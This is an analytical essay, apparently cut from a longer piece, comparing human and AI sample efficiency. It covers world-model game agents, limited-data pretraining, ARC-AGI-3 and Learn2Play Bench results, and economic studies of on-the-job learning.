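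| 20 to 100 | Kangaroo 62, BattleZone 35, Hero 29, Ms. Pac-Man 29, Frostbite 25 |
| Under 20 | Alien 19, Amidar 10, Chopper Command 6, Seaquest 5, Private Eye 0.1, Freeway 0 |

These scores average about 270, a little above the reported mean, but a handful of very high scores pull up the average. The program beat the human player in 15 games and lost in 11. It does best in fast games that give points often, and many of its worst results come from games with mazes or rare rewards. In Private Eye, the human player scored nearly 70,000 points and the program scored 100. The LessWrong essay attributes this to missing prior knowledge, which fits the experiment by Dubey and colleagues. A person who sees a key and a door knows to try the key on the door before earning any points.

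The low data use comes at a price in simulated play. The search before each real move takes 16 imagined moves. Training costs far more. The program makes one update per real move, with 256 stored moments in each update and 16 imagined moves for each moment:

256 × 16 = 4,096 imagined moves for every real one.

Over the whole two hours, that comes to about 410 million imagined moves, or more than 300 days of nonstop play, if every stored moment gets a new search and each simulation adds one move. A world model may not be necessary, since BBF, which has none, reached a mean of 2.25 on the same test with a larger network and more reuse of its stored experience. Its median was lower, at 0.92.

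*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applies the idea to Minecraft, a game with a large three-dimensional world. Its agent, Dreamer 4, has to find a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version, which learned by playing, found diamonds within 100 million steps. That is about 58 days at 20 steps a second, whereas experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

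Dreamer 4 never played the game during training. It learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, in three phases:

1. One network learns to compress video frames, and another learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions. This second network is the world model.
2. The team continues training the world model so that it also predicts what the recorded player did and what reward followed. At this point the agent can imitate people.
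3. The agent starts from a recorded situation and chooses an action. The world model generates the next frame, the agent chooses again, and so on. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more predicted reward than expected, and less likely otherwise, while a penalty keeps the agent close to the human style of play.

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, and that it did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that used 100 times as much data. According to the LessWrong essay, the world model needed the players' mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings to learn most of what actions do. It could learn the rest from plain video. However, obtaining some diamonds doesn't show that the agent can find them reliably, and 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time work.

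AI companies have made little use of imagined practice with language models, beyond narrow cases such as simulated customers. According to the essay, this is because running a piece of code to see if it works is cheaper than training a network to imagine the result. Imagined practice should help more where real attempts are slow or expensive, as they are in much office work.

Whether mental rehearsal explains human efficiency depends on how much people rehearse. At EfficientZero's rate, someone who played for two hours would need 300 days of mental play. A commenter asked Byrnes whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously, much faster than real time. Byrnes replied that he didn't find that plausible, but gave no reasons. People may also get more from each rehearsal because they use a better method. The same commenter observed that people plan in large steps, such as "find iron,"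 while most of these programs imagine one small action after another.

### More from the same text

Companies have had little reason to train AI models on less text. According to the LessWrong essay, repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as adding new text, but new text has usually been cheaper. Some of the gap in data needs between people and AI may therefore come from what companies chose to optimize.

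*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when computation is unlimited. Training a large model on the same text many times normally leads it to memorize the text. To reduce this problem, the paper uses regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, and ensembling, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, the best combination had an estimated lowest error that the baseline method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach. This estimate is the limit of a fitted curve, and no actual model reached it. In practice, a single model an eighth the size of the ensemble kept 83 percent of the benefit from ensembling.

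The starting amount is close to the 280 million tokens that Patel estimates a person hears and reads by age 18, so this is nearly a test of learning language from a human amount of data. Even with unlimited computation, these methods get only as much from the starting amount as the baseline gets from about a billion tokens, and Olmo received more than 5,000 times that. The paper predicts that the gain will persist with larger amounts of text, but a constant factor of five is small compared with that gap.

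Another approach, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025 as synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, generates new training text from existing text. A program finds pairs of documents on similar subjects, and a model learns to write one document of each pair from the other. The model then writes many new documents. This method uses what related documents have in common, in addition to the relationships between words within a document that a model learns in ordinary pretraining. In runs of up to a trillion tokens, according to the LessWrong essay, it achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. The method doesn't rely entirely on the original text, because it uses a separate model that measures similarity to find the pairs.

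The essay also describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a model on cellular automata before training it on text. Cellular automata are grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbors. Every sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence to predict what came next. After 160 million tokens of cellular automata, ordinary language training went 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones.

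This result weakens the genome argument a little, because it shows that useful preparation needn't take much storage. A rule for a cellular automaton is very short, yet practice on such rules left a network better prepared for language. A genome could specify something similar, such as patterns of activity that train a brain before birth. This is speculation, and a speedup of 1.6 times is tiny compared with the gap between people and AI.

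### Is an algorithm missing?

The LessWrong essay attributes most of the gap to people's prior knowledge, their larger networks and probably their practice on a world model, and to companies having had little reason to economize on data. It says that closing the rest would take known methods such as world models, replay and synthetic data, nearly all of which save data by using more computation. The essay argues partly against Byrnes, who guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch with the right algorithm. Like Byrnes, Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, believes that something fundamental is missing, but he concludes that AGI is far away because nobody knows what the missing piece is.

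In his replies, Byrnes says that his low estimate rests mainly on his view of how much computation the brain performs, not on sample efficiency, so explaining away the data gap would leave most of his case intact. He concedes that it is coherent to think of the brain as a language model with 100 trillion weights. He rejects the idea because brains learn continually, plan with a world model, don't learn purely by imitation and have wiring that looks nothing like a language model's layers. These differences are real, but he doesn't show which of them reduce the amount of data people need, or by how much.

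Experiments with simulated students give some support to the missing-algorithm explanation. Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues note in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) that students who use tutoring software typically master a skill within about a dozen tries. Their program learned fractions and long addition about as quickly, using three mechanisms for each skill. One searches for the shortest calculation that reproduces a worked example, another learns where on the page the calculation applies, and the third learns when to use it. Learning slowed by orders of magnitude when they merged the three mechanisms into two, and again when they merged those into one. An error is easier to correct when it can be traced to the calculation, the place or the timing. However, the program starts with basic arithmetic functions, while the reinforcement learning program in the comparison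 starts with nothing, and a page of fractions is much simpler than a language.

Patel argues from the size calculation that if unlimited weights cut the data needed by only a factor of 10, and people are thousands to millions of times more efficient, then people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether." The calculation rules out size as the main explanation of the gap in text. It doesn't settle the argument between Byrnes and the essay's author, because the constants in the equation describe networks that start from random weights and learn by one particular method. Better starting assumptions, a world model or an unknown learning rule would each change the constants and put the learner on a different curve.

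The two agree more than their conclusions suggest, since the essay's author also thinks some ideas are missing, especially for training world models that carry over to new situations. They disagree about how strange those ideas will be and how much computation they will take. The essay's author can point to working programs, but only for games and similar bounded tasks. In language, where the gap is largest, existing methods reduce the data needed by a factor of 5 or perhaps 20, and closing the rest of the gap would take a further factor of at least a thousand.

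## Tests that give people and AI the same unfamiliar material

When researchers compare the number of words people hear with the number of tokens models process, the learners differ in their data, tasks and starting points. Researchers can remove some of these differences by inventing material that neither people nor models have seen, giving both the same instructions, and counting how much practice each needs. Prior knowledge still affects the result, as it did in the ladder game of Dubey and colleagues, but the unit of experience is the same for people and models.

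### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

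Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go." Players can still use a basic grasp of objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

The score depends on how many moves an agent needs compared with a human baseline:

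level score = (baseline moves ÷ agent's moves)², up to 115 percent

If the baseline is 10 moves, an agent that takes 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 50 gets 4 percent. The harness stops the agent after 50 moves to save money, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 40 percent.

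Only moves that affect the game count toward the score, so an agent can reason for any length of time between them without penalty. This makes the score close to a direct measure of sample efficiency, because it depends on how much experience of the game the agent needed, not how much computation it used.

### The people behind the baseline

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten first-time players tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished it.

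When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later found that this rewarded luck. In one game, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest move count impossible, however well the person played afterward. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 percent, so that one weak level would no longer ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. The two changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI, so they explain almost none of the rise that followed.

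The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize released records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players finished the game in only 145 of those attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while two of 14 finished another. OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48 percent.

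The median can also come from a stronger group of players on later levels, because it only includes people who got that far. In the game su15, 13 people played but only three got past level 4, so the baseline for levels 5 to 9 is the median of those three. Matching the baseline on late levels is therefore harder than matching a typical member of the public.

### From under 1 percent to 99.9 percent

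No leading model reached 1 percent at launch. The Decoder reports a best score of 0.37 percent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while the April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 0.50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An agent earns about 4 percent or more for any level it finishes within the limit, so these models must have failed nearly every level rather than finished them slowly.

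By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported results for the newer GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing a long session. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on 55 private games at each setting for how much it reasons before answering.

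| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra beat the median successful person on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer moves per level on average. Once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually uses about as many moves as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to still use fewer moves even after AI could finish the games.

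The score of 62.7 percent is harder to interpret because it depends on both how many moves an agent takes and which levels it fails. An agent would score about 63 percent if it finished every level with 26 percent more moves than the baseline, or if it played perfectly on the levels it finished but failed about a third of the levels, weighted by importance.

Although Astra used few moves, its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter harness cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. The foundation spent about $13 per human attempt before bonuses, mostly for participants' time and willingness to take part.

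### What a model keeps between moves

The harness matters mostly because it determines what information the model can still see from earlier moves. Before each move, a reasoning model writes a long private text working out what to do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted this text after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

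The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells (64 × 64), so the record had room for about 42 frames. Successful players in a later study averaged about 950 moves per game. For most of a game that long, the record would no longer include frames from the early levels, where players learn the rules.

OpenAI changed both settings, retaining the reasoning and using compaction, which replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Astra also used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter harness on the games it solved with both harnesses.

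Astra's scores at different effort levels fit this explanation. With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helps, probably because the model has to reconstruct so much before each move. When its reasoning was retained, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest effort level. The model's ability still matters a great deal, since Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol under the official test's more restrictive conditions.

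ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike, and because a future AGI should be able to manage with visible notes. Those are good reasons to use it for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember their thoughts between moves.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's top score depends on a proprietary harness and heavy prompt optimization. The score does depend on a proprietary harness, but the claim about prompt optimization doesn't fit the foundation's description of that harness, which mentions retained reasoning and compaction but no advice about the games. Harnesses that do include such advice can help on one game and not on another. In tests for the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent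 on a variant of one game with a harness that Duke University researchers built, and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero both with and without that harness. Astra's near-perfect score covers 55 games that, at least in principle, OpenAI could not see in advance.

A better reason for doubt is that a company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them without seeing any of the private ones. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' numerical color codes in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. If Astra had practiced on similar games, it would still have a real ability to learn new ones quickly, but its result would be weaker evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar kind of problem. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, said at the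 launch that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. His foundation now calls Astra's result a step change but does not claim that the model is AGI.

### Twenty games with strange rules

ARC-AGI-3 measures performance on a first encounter, while *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement over repeated attempts at 20 text games with hidden rules. A player reads a description of the situation, picks an action from a list and reads what happened. Some rules contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. Because the games use text, players don't have to interpret a grid of colors, and the odd rules make it harder to win by recalling how similar games work.

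An agent plays most games five times in a row, and five harder games ten times, keeping whatever its harness preserves from earlier rounds. Its weights never change. The researchers ran three independent trials of each game and divided every raw score by a reference score, the best result known or estimated to be possible, so that 100 means the same thing in each game. They then calculated:

peak score = average, over the trials, of the best round in each trial

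mean score = average over all rounds

learning gain = average of the last k rounds − average of the first k rounds

Here k is 2 for the five-round games and 3 for the ten-round games. If an agent's best rounds in three trials are 40, 60 and 80, its peak score is 60. The five harder games together count as much as the other 15.

College students played the same games, with 21 to 30 students per game, and could not use code or AI tools. The agents ran in harnesses such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that can run programs and save files.

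| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
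| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top human players outperform the best agents, but this conclusion depends on how they chose the players. For each game, they picked the student with the highest peak score and compared that score with the agents'. The "best student" could therefore be up to 20 different people, each chosen after the results were known.

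Choosing this way lets luck raise the human figure. If 25 equally skilled students had best rounds that varied by chance around 60, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the highest of the 25 would average about 84. Real students differ in skill, so the winners are probably better than average, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of the 84.3 is skill. The agents had no such advantage, because the researchers averaged each agent's three trials instead of keeping the best. A fairer comparison would choose the top students by their results in some games and score them on the others.

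The order reverses on mean score, where Opus 5.5 leads the best students by 7.5 points. It leads even though the selection still favors the students, since someone with a very high best round usually has a higher average too. But mean score penalizes experiments, because a player who gives up a round to test a strange idea loses points even if the idea helps later. Peak score is the better measure if only the best result matters, and mean score is better if every attempt has real consequences, as with paying customers.

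The average peak score across all students was 43.6, below every agent in the study except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. Some students may not have tried very hard, although the researchers paid extra for the highest scores. An employer would compare an agent with a capable and motivated worker, who would probably score between the average student and the winners.

### Which memories help

Li and colleagues also used these games to compare ways of carrying experience from one round to the next. The table gives peak scores for three models, with the learning gain in brackets.

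| What carries over | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 (0.3) | 53.4 (−5.1) | 48.7 (−0.1) |
| Full record of earlier rounds | 63.3 (16.9) | 60.9 (11.4) | 48.7 (5.9) |
| Short lessons after each round (Reflexion) | 61.6 (14.8) | 64.8 (11.6) | 53.5 (3.6) |
| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 59.9 (8.3) | 60.2 (12.3) | 51.9 (−0.4) |
| An evolving prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | 62.4 (1.8) | 66.1 (9.4) | 47.5 (7.4) |
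| Routines from successful rounds (AWM) | 56.1 (4.8) | 50.7 (0.7) | 47.0 (−2.9) |
| Whatever the agent keeps in OpenCode | 68.5 (17.1) | 74.5 (21.3) | 34.0 (9.2) |

Without memory, none of the models improved from round to round, which confirms that the gains with memory came from experience. The researchers emphasize that a plain record can beat more elaborate methods, as it did for Kimi K3. With Opus 5, however, EvoTest and Reflexion reached higher peaks than the plain record. Averaged over the three models, the plain record had the highest mean score and learning gain, while Reflexion had the highest peak.

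Summaries can also preserve a mistake. In a game about making gems, Opus 5 with EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its later prompt prohibited all fusion at that level and the next, including combinations it hadn't tested, and its score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791. With the original record, the model could have seen that the rule was based on one failure.

The two stronger models did best in OpenCode, probably because it let them decide when to review old results, run a calculation or check a plan. OpenCode was the worst choice for GPT-5 Mini, whose peak was lower there than with no memory. Models did better still in their developers' own harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a gain about as large as many of the differences between models.

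### How people and agents explore

Move counts show how quickly someone learned, but not what the person was thinking. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk continuously while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them with 119 completed by language models in specially built harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labeling. The researchers checked samples of its labels and agreed, for example, with 97 of 100 that marked when a player first understood a rule.

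People tried things just to see what would happen more often than the models did. When seeking information, people explored something unfamiliar without a definite hypothesis in 40.6 percent of their actions, compared with 10.7 percent for the models. Both tested a specific hypothesis in 49 percent. However, another 35.5 percent of the models' information-seeking actions combined several kinds of exploration, so the true difference may be smaller.

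People also described rules more loosely than the models did. One player said that an enemy followed her path but didn't work out how many moves behind it was. That was enough for her to plan a detour. Such rough descriptions appeared in half of the human games and 14.3 percent of the models' games. The models tended to give exact quantities, such as a movement of six pixels or a patrol that repeats every eight moves. Exact descriptions work well in a small game with fixed rules but may become impractical in a setting too large to model in full.

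Both groups corrected their mistakes at similar rates:

| Type of mistake | People corrected | Models corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about a rule | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Plan that failed | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| Wrong key or misplaced click | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

Models write down many explicit claims that a researcher can check, while people leave much of their thinking unsaid, so the large difference in the number of false beliefs doesn't mean that models were wrong 40 times as often. The study also includes only completed games, so the correction rates leave out everyone who held on to a wrong idea and gave up.

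On average, the models recognized a rule 24 moves after first seeing it in action, while people took 91. Some of this difference is probably an effect of the method, because Liu and colleagues had told participants that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, and people may voice an insight well after they have it.

The students in Learn2Play Bench also seemed more willing than the agents to change course. In games that stayed the same between rounds, Li and colleagues scored how similar each round's actions were to those of the previous round, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents. After a round that went worse than the one before, the students set a new personal best in the next round 33 percent of the time, and the agents 22 percent. This second difference is weak evidence because the students recovered only 13 times out of 39, and with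 four fewer recoveries the rates would be nearly equal. The students were also chosen for their high peaks, which favors people who set new records. The agents in this comparison included one with no memory between rounds and did not include Claude Code.

### The same facts, taught to people and to weights

In all of these games, the models learned from their context. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, tested what happens when a model has to learn new facts by changing its weights. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill, for example Lincoln first, then Presley, Kennedy, Einstein and Roosevelt. Learners saw only statements about neighbors in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Presley," and had to answer true or false. The 72 human participants went through all eight statements 20 times with corrections.

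The researchers fine-tuned three open models of about 70 billion weights each on the same statements. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and kept the original weights fixed. In a separate test, they put the statements and correct answers in the models' context instead.

| Learner | Repetitions to exceed 90 percent correct |
|---|---|
| Models with the statements in context | 2 |
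| People | 10 |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 |

Fine-tuning therefore took about 3.5 times as many repetitions as people needed, and people needed about five times as many as in-context learning. The fine-tuning figure of 35 depends on the training settings, which the researchers chose after a brief search. The gap between people and fine-tuning is still far smaller than the ratios for pretraining, partly because the models had already learned English and who the people in the material were.

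People and the models differed more when they had to use what they had learned. The final test included reversed statements, such as "Presley is worse than Lincoln," and comparisons between people who weren't neighbors in the ranking. Human accuracy averaged 90 percent when Einstein ranked above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86 percent when he ranked below. The fine-tuned models averaged 79 and 73 percent. The models did no better than chance on the reversed statements, and more repetition would be unlikely to help, since they already remembered the original statements perfectly.

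The human figures exclude 18 participants who hadn't learned the original statements well enough, while every fine-tuning run passed that check. This raises the human average above what randomly chosen recruits would score. The exclusions don't explain why the models failed on reversed statements, because the remaining participants had learned the original statements no better than the models had.

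The best participants had turned the separate statements into one ranked list without anyone telling them to. People who reported using a list in the test scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. Llama 3.1, one of the models, hadn't made such a list from the original statements, but it also answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put one in its context.

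Newer models seem to make useful summaries without help. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra turned each game into compact notes of positions, rules and planned moves, using a shorthand it devised without being asked. So the 2025 finding may no longer hold for the best models working in context. However, Astra's notes don't change its weights, and the failure of fine-tuning on reversed facts is a separate problem.

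### Minutes of play and months of work

These experiments make it hard to argue that AI agents adapt slowly within a task. With a harness that preserves their reasoning, the best agents learn a small unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical successful person. Newer models have appeared since, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of ability. ARC-AGI-3 can't reveal much more about such models when they use their own companies' harnesses, because a score of 99.9 percent leaves almost no room for improvement.

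The first difference between a job and these games is length. The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, or more than 8,000 such attempts. An agent can keep a whole game in its context window with a summary or two, but six months of work would require many summaries. Each one could lose a detail or turn one failure into a general rule, as happened with the gems.

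The games are also deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. One try is enough to learn that a key moves a block. Suppose instead that Ana, the programmer from the earlier example, suspects that a new invoice format reduces customer rejections from 10 percent of invoices to 5 percent. She would need several hundred invoices in each format to be fairly sure. Results at work may also arrive weeks later, after several other things have changed, and people may disagree about the goal.

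Learn2Play Bench is a little more like real work, because half of its games change their characters or layout between rounds while keeping the same rules. In a separate test over ten rounds, Li and colleagues compared these games with versions that stayed the same. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per round when nothing changed and by 3.5 when the surface details did. For Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, the improvement per round dropped from 4.9 points to 2.2. In some games, weaker agents remembered which menu item worked without understanding why, and chose the same position after the menu changed.

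ARC Prize acknowledges that its games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest adding hidden conditions, random outcomes and delayed effects, along with larger projects such as building an automated sorting system from parts. These changes would make a single session more like work, but measuring on-the-job learning would also require bringing the agent back days or weeks later to test what it remembered. None of these experiments did that with the agents. In Learn2Play Bench, the researchers switched off Claude Code's lasting memory so that each trial would start fresh.

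## What people learn at work, and whether AI agents lack it

A seven-minute game leaves out most of what Ana learns in her first year as a programmer. By the end of that year, she can fix in an hour billing errors that would once have taken her two days. On-the-job learning comes from doing the work, and it improves how she handles later tasks, including ones she hasn't seen before. It doesn't include the general programming skill she arrived with and will take to her next employer, or what she learned in her first week from the setup guide, which contains lessons from other people's work. Remembering a server's name doesn't count either, because it saves her from looking it up but doesn't help her with an unfamiliar bug.

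She learns roughly four kinds of things. She learns facts about the workplace, such as that the billing module has two versions because one old customer never switched. She learns unwritten procedure, such as not releasing code on a Friday. She develops judgment from feedback, including a sense of how much testing a small change needs. She also gets to know her colleagues, including who understands the tax rules and who approves code after only skimming it. The company could write down most of the facts and some of the procedure. Judgment is harder to write down because it comes from many cases that differ in small ways, and few people would put their opinions of colleagues in a shared file.

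### How quickly people improve

Economists usually measure all of this together, as a rise in output, and mostly in manual jobs where output is easy to count. Jovanovic (1995) gives a range from a few percent in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. Some of what looks like learning comes from investment, because companies train staff and assign extra engineers when they start making something new.

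*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) uses unusually clear data: monthly records from Safelite, then the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. The study followed 1,225 workers from their first month for up to 19 months. After a year, their output was 53 percent higher than at the start. Hourly pay stayed flat over the same period, so wage data alone would not have shown the learning.

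Weak workers tend to leave, which makes the remaining group look better even if nobody has learned anything. Shaw and Lazear avoided this problem by comparing each worker's output with the same worker's earlier output. Without this comparison, the early part of the learning curve was more than 50 percent steeper.

Effort is harder to separate from skill. During the study, Safelite was moving its installers from hourly pay to piece rates (payment per windshield). Installers' output rose 62 percent during their first year under hourly pay and 37 percent under piece rates. Hourly workers may have begun working harder once they saw how much more their long-serving colleagues earned. Workers on piece rates had a reason to hurry from the start, so the 37 percent is probably closer to the effect of learning alone.

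Fitting windshields is also simple work, and Shaw and Lazear expect simple jobs to have steeper and shorter learning curves than complex ones. The published version of their paper, *Tenure and output* (2008), places the steep part in the first eight months. Weiss found something similar among newly hired production workers, who improved a lot in their first few months but not noticeably after six months.

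### When a company forgets

Improvement can also reverse. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the labor that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Engineers had long used a rule of thumb for aircraft:

hours for the nth plane = hours for the first plane × n^θ

Each doubling of n multiplies the hours by 2^θ, which is 0.8 in the traditional "20 percent" curve. The 112th plane came 6.8 doublings after the first, so it should have taken 0.8^6.8, or 22 percent, of the first plane's hours. It took about a sixth, or 226,000 hours, so Lockheed learned slightly faster than the curve predicts.

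The hours then rose to a peak at plane 181 in March 1980, which the formula can't explain. Orders were erratic, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Aircraft makers lay off workers when production falls and often can't get the same people back later. The union contract made this worse, because workers moved between jobs by seniority and one opening could lead to changes in as many as ten positions. Benkard found evidence that the company's experience faded over time. He also found that experience with older models only partly carried over to newer ones, and Lockheed had introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978. The data can't separate what individual workers forgot from what the company lost through layoffs.

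In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) examined hundreds of processes along a car plant's assembly line. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge didn't stay with them. This fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity, which could presumably preserve a lesson after the worker who discovered it left.

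An AI agent with no lasting memory is a little like a workforce that is entirely replaced every night. That turnover would have been ruinous at Lockheed, but it might have done much less harm at the car plant, provided that somebody kept noticing problems and changing the process. Most offices are probably more like Lockheed, since few of them measure every step of their work.

### The same code, with and without experience

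In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI agents, timed experienced people and newcomers as they fixed real problems in METR's own code. The experienced people were the code's maintainers, and the newcomers were outside contractors. Maintainers then scored each fix from 0 to 1, where 1 meant they could accept it unchanged. The paper gives times for both groups on only four problems.

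| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Score of the contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step that failed because of a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| A missing correction in a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Half of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slight variant | 1 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The difference in minutes varied less than these ratios, with contractors needing 64 to 93 extra minutes whether a maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. Four problems are too few to be sure, but this looks like a fixed amount of time spent finding one's way around the code. If so, a newcomer wouldn't take two weeks to do a maintainer's one-day task.

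Some of the extra time had little to do with METR in particular. Contractors sometimes didn't know a tool or statistical method that the code used. In recordings of other short tasks, many contractors spent at least a quarter of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Kwa and colleagues also gave the problems to agents built on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). These agents had almost the opposite difficulty, knowing the tools but struggling with the larger context of the codebase. They failed to add the simple comments in about 30 attempts. Overall, they did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. An agent's score on self-contained tasks is therefore a better guide to how it compares with a newcomer than with an experienced employee.

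### Patel's bottleneck argument

Patel's essay of June 2025 makes the difference between newcomers and experienced workers central to the question of what AI can replace. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than because they accumulate context, examine their own failures and make small improvements.
2. Language models don't accumulate these things from one session to the next.
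3. A model therefore can't replace an experienced worker, even if it does as well as a newcomer.

His evidence comes mostly from his podcast. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, find clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, which he found impressive, but they didn't improve with practice as a person would. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what interested him and the audience. He still hired a person for the transcripts, although a model could technically do the work.

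Experience adds more to a worker's value in some jobs than in others. A windshield installer who never improved would still do about two thirds of an experienced installer's work. A machine that started 53 percent above a human beginner would match the experienced installer without learning anything. Patel accepts that models may start above the average person at many tasks, so his conclusion also requires that experience add more than this head start. That is more plausible for work on a large codebase than for installing windshields.

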